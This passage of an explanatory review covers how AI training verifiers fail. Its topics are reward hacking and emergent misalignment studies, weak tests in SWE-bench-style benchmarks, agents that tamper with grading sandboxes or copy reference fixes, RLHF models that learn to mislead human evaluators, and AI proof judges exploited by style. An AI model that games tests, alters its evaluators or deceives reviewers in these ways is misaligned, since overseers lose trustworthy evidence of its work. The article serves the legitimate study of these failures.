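R. Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, which makes J zero, yet its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the model had already seen many of the test problems. The cause matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

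### Why an audit before training can miss errors

An audit of a fixed sample can easily miss a rare error that later appears in training. Suppose a model triggers an exploitable error once in 100,000 answers. An audit of 10,000 answers has a 90% chance of missing it. A training run of 500 steps with 256 answers each produces 128,000 answers and has a 72% chance of triggering it. One occurrence may not be enough to make the model trigger the error regularly, but each one the check accepts makes the next more likely.

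The model's mistakes might also become harder to catch as it improves during training, since Zhou and colleagues found that AI verifiers miss more of a stronger model's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi treat this as a hypothesis for verifiers that have an answer key or tests, because nobody has measured it directly during reinforcement learning.

Some exploits require skills that a model acquires only later in training. In another study from the review, Wu and Tang let models overwrite the program that evaluated them. The first attempts failed and the models returned to honest work, so an audit during that period would have found little wrong. Later attempts succeeded, and one model eventually cheated in 99.9% of its answers and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

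Audits before training are still useful. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded how often weak tests accepted wrong ones. The tasks with many such errors were mostly the ones where training later rewarded wrong programs. The audit worked because the model kept making the same kinds of mistake. To catch new kinds, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward.

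### Whether the effects spread to other behaviour

A model is reward hacking when it earns rewards without doing the task as intended. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations. This is a form of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

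*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the Anthropic team's experiment. The team told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents describing them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheats worked, and tested it on other tasks. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the resulting models sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals.

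Anthropic's models and training tasks are not public, so Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, rebuilt the experiment with four open models. Most of their models learned to cheat, but few became consistently misaligned. In one scenario, an AI trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague for misconduct. One small model did so in 65% of trials, but its average rate of misbehaviour across all the tests was 12.8%. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, learned to cheat when its instructions described the cheats, but its misbehaviour hardly increased. Training on the invented documents also made two of the four models more misaligned before they had learned to cheat, so cheating may not be the only cause of misalignment.

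Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so only a program that cheated could pass. Misaligned behaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to, and it was lower when they had closed the loopholes. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had not cheated. The wider harm therefore seems to depend both on the cheating and on how the model understands it.

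The researchers also tried to give the model this understanding in advance, with about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke more favourably of reward hacking, but its stated views poorly predicted the effect of further training. After learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents.

Teaching a model good principles first does not reliably prevent it from learning to cheat. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, and its cheating rate on one set of new coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Versions first trained to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, also learned to cheat on code, though they cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks unlike those in training.

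In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems. The models trained on the rules eventually complied about as often as the original model. In 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did so in 34% of its harmful answers.

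Most of this evidence concerns deliberate cheating, which the models could often recognise as cheating. Zhang's wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and Zhang did not test whether rewarding them affects behaviour elsewhere, so we can't assume that every weak test suite makes a model malicious.

The link to real incidents is also uncertain. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that training which rewards rule-breaking may have contributed to recent cases of AI agents attacking real computer systems during tests. Anthropic investigated the incidents involving its own models in September 2026 and could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning was less common in its newer models, and suggested that changes to their training tasks were responsible.

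## Software tests written for human patches

AI coding agents edit files and run commands by themselves. Developers now train and rank them with tests that programmers wrote to check each other's work. Those tests were originally one safeguard among several.

On an open-source project, someone reports a bug or a missing feature in an issue. A contributor then submits a patch, a set of changes to the code, in a pull request. The project's maintainers read the patch, discuss it with the contributor and often ask for changes before merging it into the project. The pull request usually includes a few new tests, and the maintainers rerun the older ones to catch accidental damage. Because the contributor understands the task and a maintainer reads the code, the tests mainly need to catch slips. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, programmers write such tests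 to validate one specific change, not as a standard for every possible solution.

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, made these tests the whole verdict. Each task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 projects written in Python. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests.
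2. It writes a patch.
3. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, and shows whether the patch has broken anything else.
4. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Nobody reads the patch being graded. The benchmark's builders know that the tests accept the original human fix (the reference patch), but one correct patch per task can't be used to measure the false-positive rate. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The engineers looked for unclear descriptions and for tests that would reject a correct fix, so the review did more to reduce false negatives than false positives.

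Much of the recent evidence involves two later benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro uses longer tasks from other projects but takes its tests from human changes in the same way. DeepSWE has 113 original tasks, with tests that its developers wrote to accept any correct solution.

### Automated repair in the 2010s

Researchers had this problem before language models could program. GenProg, an early repair system, made changes to faulty code and favoured the versions that passed more tests. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the patches and found a correct one for only 2 of the 105 defects.

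Part of the gap came from faulty grading. Some test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not that its output was correct. For 37 of the 55 defects, no reported patch gave the right output even on the tests' own inputs. Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right output on those inputs, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or leaving a function early. If the tests barely exercise a feature, a patch that deletes it removes the bug and still passes. Some of these deletions removed useful features or opened security holes. Tests for human patches have little need to guard against this, because a programmer is unlikely to fix a feature by deleting it.

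Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, while GenProg found passing patches for 18. When they corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again on those defects, it produced no patches. The better tests stopped the false positives but didn't lead GenProg to correct fixes, which may have been outside the range of changes it could make.

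### Tests that miss wrong behaviour

Today's agents read the issue and usually attempt a real fix, but many of their passing patches are still wrong. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests, from the benchmark's 30 top-ranked agents. They used a language model to strengthen the tests. The model first wrote tests for code that the reference patch affected but the existing tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong variants of the reference patch, and new tests to catch the variants that still passed.

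The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place. In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, had to pass a database password to another program as text, but a user may have entered the password as a number. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches passed without converting numbers to text. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

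A manual inspection found 53 tasks whose new tests unfairly required details specific to the reference patch. Yu and colleagues corrected those tests before calculating the 19.78% figure. If they had excluded the 53 tasks instead, the figure would have been 15.2%.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *TestJack* that SWE-ABS bases its expected results on the reference patch, so it can fail patches for choices that the task description leaves open, such as the wording of an error message. In their method, an AI agent reads the description and one particular patch, then writes tests for requirements that the patch may violate. A test counts against the patch only if the reference passes it, the patch fails it and a second agent agrees that the description requires the behaviour. When most models missed a requirement that the description only implied, the researchers blamed the description.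 Even so, they rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing patches across five benchmarks.

A third audit, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), reached a very different figure for one of those benchmarks. It examined passing DeepSWE patches and SWE-smith, the training data of an open coding agent. SWE-smith's developers had kept each example because its patch passed the tests.

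| Audit | Source of the patches | Passing patches examined | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 11,041 | 19.8% |
| Yao and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| Yao and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| Yao and colleagues | DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| Rajan | DeepSWE | 1,344 | 0.9% |
| Rajan | SWE-smith training data | 873 | 6.9% |

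The two figures for SWE-bench Verified come from different methods and different agents. Yu and colleagues used leaderboard entries from 2025 and earlier, while Yao and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.6.

The two DeepSWE audits disagree mainly about what counts as wrong. Of Rajan's 1,344 patches, 542 (40%) gave a different result from the reference on something the instructions stated, which is close to the share that Yao and colleagues rejected. But two AI reviewers agreed that only 47 of the 542 were wrong, and a stricter AI review confirmed 12 and left 15 undecided. Rajan describes the confirmed rate, 0.9% of all the patches, as a lower bound. No human judged these patches, and the audits used different versions of the benchmark, so the true rate could lie almost anywhere between 0.9% and about 40%. The tests that DeepSWE's developers wrote from scratch are therefore not clearly better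 or worse than the inherited ones.

### Searching for wrong patches that pass

The agents in those audits had been asked to solve the tasks, but Rajan also had AI models look for patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. The sample was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from Django or the astronomy library Astropy. The attacking model saw the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and proposed up to three patches per task.

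Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference on 6 to 12 more inputs, and counted a task as hackable if any passing patch behaved differently from the reference. A patch can differ on an unusual input and still be a valid fix, so Rajan also counted the tasks where a passing patch differed on an input described in the issue.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the issue described |
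|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. Some of the successful patches checked for the tested inputs and handled only those. Both models were run against the same tests, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. A stronger model may find wrong patches that pass for tasks that look safe today.

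Comparing the patches with the reference also removed many false alarms. When Sonnet 5.5 had not seen the reference, 31% of its passing "exploits" were correct fixes. The shortest patch that passes is often the right one for a small bug, although the model may also have remembered some fixes from its training.

Hackability estimates the share of tasks on which an attacker can get a wrong patch past the tests. It isn't comparable with the shares of patches in the earlier table, which come from audits of ordinary runs and estimate how often agents submit such a patch. On DeepSWE, a single round of attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks. Other benchmarks have flaws too. Rajan cites BenchJack, an auditing system that found 219 of them across ten benchmarks for AI agents.

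### What maintainers look for

A project may reject a patch even if it behaves correctly. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens. METR, a research organisation that studies the abilities of AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a human or a model had written each one.

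The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore rescaled the results so that a 68% acceptance rate counted as 100%. After this adjustment, the agents' merge rate was still about 24 percentage points below their test score, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

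They gave three main reasons. Some patches did not fix the issue, and others broke unrelated code. Better tests could catch both kinds of error. But many patches were poorly written, for instance because they were needlessly long or ignored the project's conventions. Tests that check only what a program does cannot detect this. This limitation matters less for human pull requests, because a maintainer reads the code anyway.

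These agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. The newest of the five models dated from late 2025. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the quality problems, and does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

### A test environment the agent can alter

An agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains the project's code and the libraries and tools it needs. SWE-Bench Pro's original grader ran the tests in the sandbox that the agent had just used. It restored the test files first, but not all the other software that the tests depended on. An agent could therefore change its grade without changing the code it submitted. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a scripted agent could get full marks without editing any source code.

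Similarly, in ordinary runs, some agents that could not download a library they needed made a counterfeit version outside their patch. Their work passed the tests in their own sandbox but failed them when Dan and colleagues applied the patch to a clean copy of the environment. The team now grades every patch this way. A clean copy does not expose counterfeits inside the patch itself, so the team searches for those separately.

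They also cut the agents off from the internet. In one earlier round, a leading model had copied the reference solution word for word from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The tests were right to accept the copied fixes, which were correct code, but it was a mistake to treat a pass as evidence that the model could have solved the task alone.

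### Which failures need an optimiser

Tests can miss wrong behaviour even when a patch's author is cooperative. Forgetting that a password might be a number is an ordinary slip that a human could also make. The agents could not see the hidden tests, so they could not adjust their patches until those tests passed. Still, this was not purely cooperative use for any model whose training had rewarded passing similar tests. Yao and colleagues suggest that agents may recognise an unstated requirement and skip it, since such training gives no credit for untested behaviour. The published figures do not show how many errors come from this and how many are ordinary slips. Rajan's attacks show that deliberate search can find wrong patches for many more tasks.

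A model can write poor code without any optimisation against the tests. If it does not know a project's conventions, it will break them even when it is trying to write good code, and the test suite will not detect this. Training on test results is unlikely to help, because it rewards good and bad style equally.

Undeserved passes through the test environment depend on changes that happen to favour the agent, but accidental changes more often make correct work fail. In 13 runs, for example, the grader crashed because an agent had rebuilt a component with a different version of a tool from the one the grader used. An agent that makes a fake library may only be trying to finish its task, but a human contributor would rarely work around an obstacle that way, and training can reinforce the habit.

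These studies mostly used the human patch as the standard of correctness, so none of them measured how often the same tests accept wrong patches from humans. They therefore cannot show that the tests are less accurate on AI work than on human work, but they do show that passing the tests is weak evidence without the review that used to accompany it.

### Tests that reject correct patches

The existing tests already reject a good deal of correct work, which complicates the seemingly obvious remedy of writing stronger ones. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

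In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type annotations. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct solution with any other function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the task description did not mention. For example, one human patch had fixed three problems with a mathematical function, and the tests checked all three, but the task description included only one. Neither flaw had mattered in the original pull request, because the same person usually wrote the patch and its tests.

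OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% rate of flawed tasks is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR found far fewer wrong rejections in a small check. Maintainers would have accepted a patch that failed the tests on only 1 of 27 issues.

A model that has seen the human fix during training can pass even an unfair test. One Django task required a parameter that the description never clearly asked for. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that the developers had added this parameter, and wrote its solution to match. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the fixes or task descriptions from memory. A rising score may therefore partly reflect better recall.

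OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice in July after estimating that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict and others too weak. Human reviewers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and an AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

### How far stronger tests help

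Additional tests can only make a suite stricter, so they reduce false positives but risk more false negatives. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *SWEPatchTest*. They had 12 coding agents write tests for 619 tasks, then ran those tests on 82,579 patches that the official tests had already classified as correct or incorrect.

The agent based on GPT-5.6 wrote the strictest tests, which rejected 88.57% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Tests by Claude Opus 4.8 were more balanced, rejecting 74.12% of the incorrect patches and accepting 76.47% of the correct ones. GPT-5.6's tests also judged every patch correctly on the largest share of tasks, but that share was only 9.21%.

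If half of a model's patches are correct, filtering them through GPT-5.6's tests would raise the share of correct patches to about 81% but discard half of the correct ones. A user who can generate more patches might accept that loss. A benchmark that used the same tests would mark half of the correct patches as failures, and training with them would often give a model no reward for a correct patch.

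These figures probably overstate the difficulty. Lu and colleagues had removed the easier tasks, and some disagreements between the generated and official tests concern points that the issue leaves open. In one example, the issue didn't mention the order of a list of network addresses or an error message for an empty setting. The official tests checked the order but didn't require the message, while the generated tests did the reverse.

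Rajan had similar trouble when asking a model to write tests that would block known wrong patches. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference patch, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Many had simple faults, such as importing code from the wrong place. An AI judge was little help in finding the good tests. It reported that one set of new tests had repaired 7 of 8 hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

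Running each new test on both patches is a much better filter. Rajan later kept only tests that the reference patch passed and the wrong patch failed, and found such a test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. Such a test may still reject a different correct solution. When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro, they addressed that risk by having 23 engineers spend 404 hours reviewing suspect tasks. If a task was reworded, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference patch had to solve it from the new description, and the solution had to pass the hidden tests.

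The repaired benchmark keeps 642 of the original 731 tasks. The best agent now passes 99.4% of them, so the tests can't be rejecting much of its correct work. But when Rajan attacked a sample of 100 repaired tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of them. For each of those 23 tasks, Rajan produced a new test that rejects the known wrong patch. Only another search could show whether other wrong patches still pass.

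## Human readers and AI judges as verifiers

No test suite can show whether a research paper is sound, so someone has to read it. Expert readers seldom check every line. They use signs such as fluent prose, correct notation and a familiar structure to decide how closely to read and which parts to doubt. This saves editors and examiners a lot of time, as it does mathematicians when they judge an argument by its "smell".

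### Why polish used to be informative

These signs don't make an argument correct, but they are informative because they were hard to produce without skills that also make correct work more likely. People who use a field's notation properly have usually spent years in that field, and a well-organised proof suggests that its author understood how the parts fit together.

Suppose that half of all manuscripts are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones are polished. A polished manuscript then has a 75% chance of being sound. If a writing tool raises the share of unsound manuscripts that are polished to 90%, that chance falls to 50%, and readers can no longer use polish to judge soundness. An editor who sends only polished manuscripts to referees now sends out 90 in every 100 instead of 60. This can happen even if every author is honest and only wants help with their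 English.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this change in 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The preprints came from three large archives and dated from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI assistance, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the word frequencies of the originals and the rewrites, and then looked for later abstracts that resembled the rewrites.

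They measured writing complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. As a proxy for quality, they used whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among papers with no sign of AI assistance, more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in all three archives. Among AI-assisted papers, it was associated with a lower chance. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference.

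If AI only made prose easier to polish, the correlation would disappear rather than reverse, so the reversal must have another cause. Authors with weaker results may have relied more on the tools, or referees may have marked down prose that sounded machine-written. The study can't separate these explanations, and its detector misses authors who edit AI text heavily. Its measure of quality is also a verdict by human reviewers, so the result shows that an editor could no longer use complexity to predict their decisions, not that complex prose fooled them.

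Judging research by its prose was always unfair to good researchers who write poor English. After adopting language models, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more papers, depending on the archive. Researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries posted 24% to 46% more. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer rely on prose will judge papers by the reputation of authors and their institutions, which would undo some of this benefit.

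### Training on human approval

The signs in manuscripts became less reliable mainly because the source of submissions changed. Training can make such signs even less reliable, because it rewards a model for whatever readers approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to score well with a reward model that has learned from people's judgments.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) affects people's ability to check a model's answers. In one task, a model answered a two-option question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to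 judge it and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot website. They had too few human judgments of programs to train one for the programming task. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

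| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Evaluators' false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training than before. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than random guessing. The false-positive rates cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so they rose because its wrong answers became more convincing.

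When answering questions, the trained models invented evidence or quoted it selectively, and gave consistent arguments for false conclusions. When programming, they wrote partly wrong programs that still passed every test the evaluators thought of. The code was harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

These evaluators had no part in the training. The models learned to exploit a substitute for human judgment, and real people had the same weaknesses. A company may therefore weaken its human review by training on a reward that imitates people like its reviewers, even if it keeps the reviewers' own verdicts out of training.

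The time limits caused some of the difficulty, since the correct answers came from people who had worked without a time limit. The models were also small and are now old. But the time limits were the same before and after training, so they don't explain why the evaluators became worse.

### Training a model to be easy to check

Developers can also reward a model for work that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

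The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. An answer key settled which solutions were actually correct. Each round went as follows:

1. They trained the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, its task was to write correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the sneaky role, its task was to write incorrect ones that the verifier scored highly.
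3. They stopped once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones.
4. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting state and began the next round.

The reward in the second step depended on how a solution's score compared with the average for its batch. A solution below the average earned −1. A solution above it earned the difference if its correctness suited the role, and lost the same amount if it didn't. For example, a wrong solution that scored 2 points above average earned 2 in the sneaky role and −2 in the helpful role.

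Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, separately trained sneaky provers found no successful attack within 8,000 steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing budget. But a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's budget made the training unstable.

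Over successive rounds, people also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they were about as accurate on these as on solutions from the original model, which had solved far fewer problems. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell because the flaws became subtler. Kirchner and colleagues caution that this last result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

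If both results hold, the same kind of training can make a model easier or harder to check, depending on whether its reward favours right or wrong answers. The game used an answer key to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but developers have no such key for the open-ended work where they most need help with checking.

Training for checkability also lowered accuracy, which the researchers call a legibility tax. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this by training one model, a solver, to find the right answer and then another, a translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator tried to make wrong answers convincing.

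The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of test problems. Its accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver. A model trained in the ordinary game reached only 22.3%, though Kim and Lee note that it had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. They did not test the rewritten solutions on people, so it is uncertain whether readers would find them easier to check.

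### AI judges

A language model can grade work far more cheaply than an expert, so developers use AI judges to rank and train models. Some of these judges make mistakes that no competent human reader would. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers submitted answers with no content, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and GPT-o1 6.0%. These models are old, but the study also found that larger judges were not reliably safer.

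A judge's reliability also depends on its type. A generative judge writes an assessment and then a verdict, while a discriminative judge only produces a score. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, simple patterns fooled generative judges in up to 77.9% of cases, while discriminative judges resisted them. However, Gupta and Joshi cite a discriminative judge that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

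Some judges that score each step of a solution respond to style, much as human readers do. In another study from the review, researchers trained a model against such a judge and then rephrased the model's answers. About 43% of the apparent improvement disappeared, even though rephrasing should leave the reasoning unchanged.

### Panels of judges

Iyengar's results suggest that a majority verdict from several judges helps mainly when the judges make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how independent AI judges' mistakes are, using nine models from seven families, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In the main task, the models decided whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used the majority answer of 100 people as the ground truth for each of the 1,000 pairs.

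For every two judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The average was φ = 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

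All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar tasks, the best single judge beat the panel. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they used the correct answers.

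Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. All the judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. Some pairs are ambiguous, and people disagree about them too, so a few of these shared errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes when choosing the better of two answers, a task on which it was much more accurate.

These figures describe judges that nobody was trying to fool. Optimising against several judges is more effective when they all share an error, because exploiting that one error can win every vote.

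### A grader for written proofs

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, saw a model in training exploit an AI judge of mathematical proofs. The proofs were in ordinary prose, so a formal proof checker could not read them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MaxProof*, describe how the company trained an earlier generation of its models with a single judge, which compared each proof with a marking scheme. For several hundred steps the scores looked healthy. A closer look at the proofs showed that the model had learned four habits:

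- It wrote longer proofs, which were more likely to contain the keywords in the marking scheme. The average length rose from about 3,500 characters to 10,000.
- It used a fixed template of numbered steps and a "verification" section, even where this made no mathematical sense.
- It wrote phrases such as "it can be shown" exactly where the hard part of the argument should have been.
- It adopted wording that this particular judge tended to reward.

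To measure the damage, MiniMax compared the training scores with those of an independent scorer. The company's blog post, *MaxProof*, reports that the share of proofs with a high training score but a low independent one rose from about 2.9% to 8.0%. A rising training score alone would not have revealed this. The company also built a dashboard that tracks nine warning signs, including length, stock openings and the gap between training and evaluation scores.

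The team also had a second judge grade 30 proofs that had received perfect scores in training. It classified 17% as correct, 50% as partly correct and 33% as wrong. Chen and colleagues call it an expert judge but also describe it as "prompted", which suggests it was a language model.

The second judge also made mistakes. One problem concerned the whole numbers that cannot be written as (x² − 1)/(y² − 1), where x and y are whole numbers greater than 1. The model's proof claimed that no odd square from 9 upwards can be written this way. The judge objected that 9 = (5² − 1)/(2² − 1), but that fraction equals 8, and 9 cannot be written this way. The claim is still false, because 225 = (26² − 1)/(2² − 1). The judge also said that the answer to a 2010 International Mathematical Olympiad problem was no, but the official answer is yes.

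Both proofs had skipped the hard part, so they still deserved low marks. But the audit shows the disagreement between the two judges more clearly than it shows how many of the 30 proofs were wrong.

For the next generation, MiniMax replaced the single judge with four layers:

1. Fixed rules give a score of zero to empty, repetitive or overlong answers before any judge reads them.
2. A separate model removes stock openings, step headings and verification sections, so that the judges see mainly the mathematics.
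3. Three judges score the result in parallel. Two use a marking scheme, and the third looks for errors without one, so a proof cannot succeed just by matching the scheme.
4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

The last layer rejects some correct proofs. MiniMax accepts this because a wrongly rejected proof is usually only one of many candidates, while a wrongly accepted one trains the model to write more proofs like it. The company therefore considers a low false-positive rate more important than average accuracy.

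Taking the lowest score helps more when the judges miss different flaws. If two judges each accept 30% of wrong proofs and their errors are independent, both will accept 9% of them. With the average correlation that Kohli measured, both would accept about 17%. Using different models and instructions should reduce this overlap but probably won't eliminate it.

When the new model was used to search for proofs, it also judged its own work. Some of the largest gains came from instructing it, as judge, to separate what a proof stated from what the judge had worked out for itself. Without that instruction, a capable judge may fill a gap without noticing and credit the author with the missing step, a mistake familiar to human examiners.

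The new model wrote 32 proofs per problem, revised the most promising ones for up to ten rounds and chose one to submit. This raised its score from 27 to 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and from 26 to 36 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. An expert review found all nine submitted proofs with full marks complete and correct. This is encouraging, but nine proofs are a small sample, and the scores reflect the search as well as the new grader.

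On one problem, the model still selected a proof for its style in the final comparisons. That proof was worth 2 points out of 7, while another candidate was worth 6.

### Whether better judges will close the gap

These failures may occur only with weak AI judges, and AI judges are improving quickly. One study that Gupta and Joshi review provides some evidence for this. Training against judges with 81% accuracy or less made a model worse, while training against judges with 92% or more improved it.

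Developers can also have a judge check the same work several times. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier that reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if no reading finds a fatal error. This verifier clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 on a measure that penalises both false positives and false negatives. If a single reading catches a certain flaw only 20% of the time, and the readings are independent, the flaw survives all eight with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Repetition doesn't help with a flaw that the model never detects, and it also increases the number of correct proofs rejected. If each reading wrongly rejects 5% of correct proofs, eight independent readings reject about 34%.

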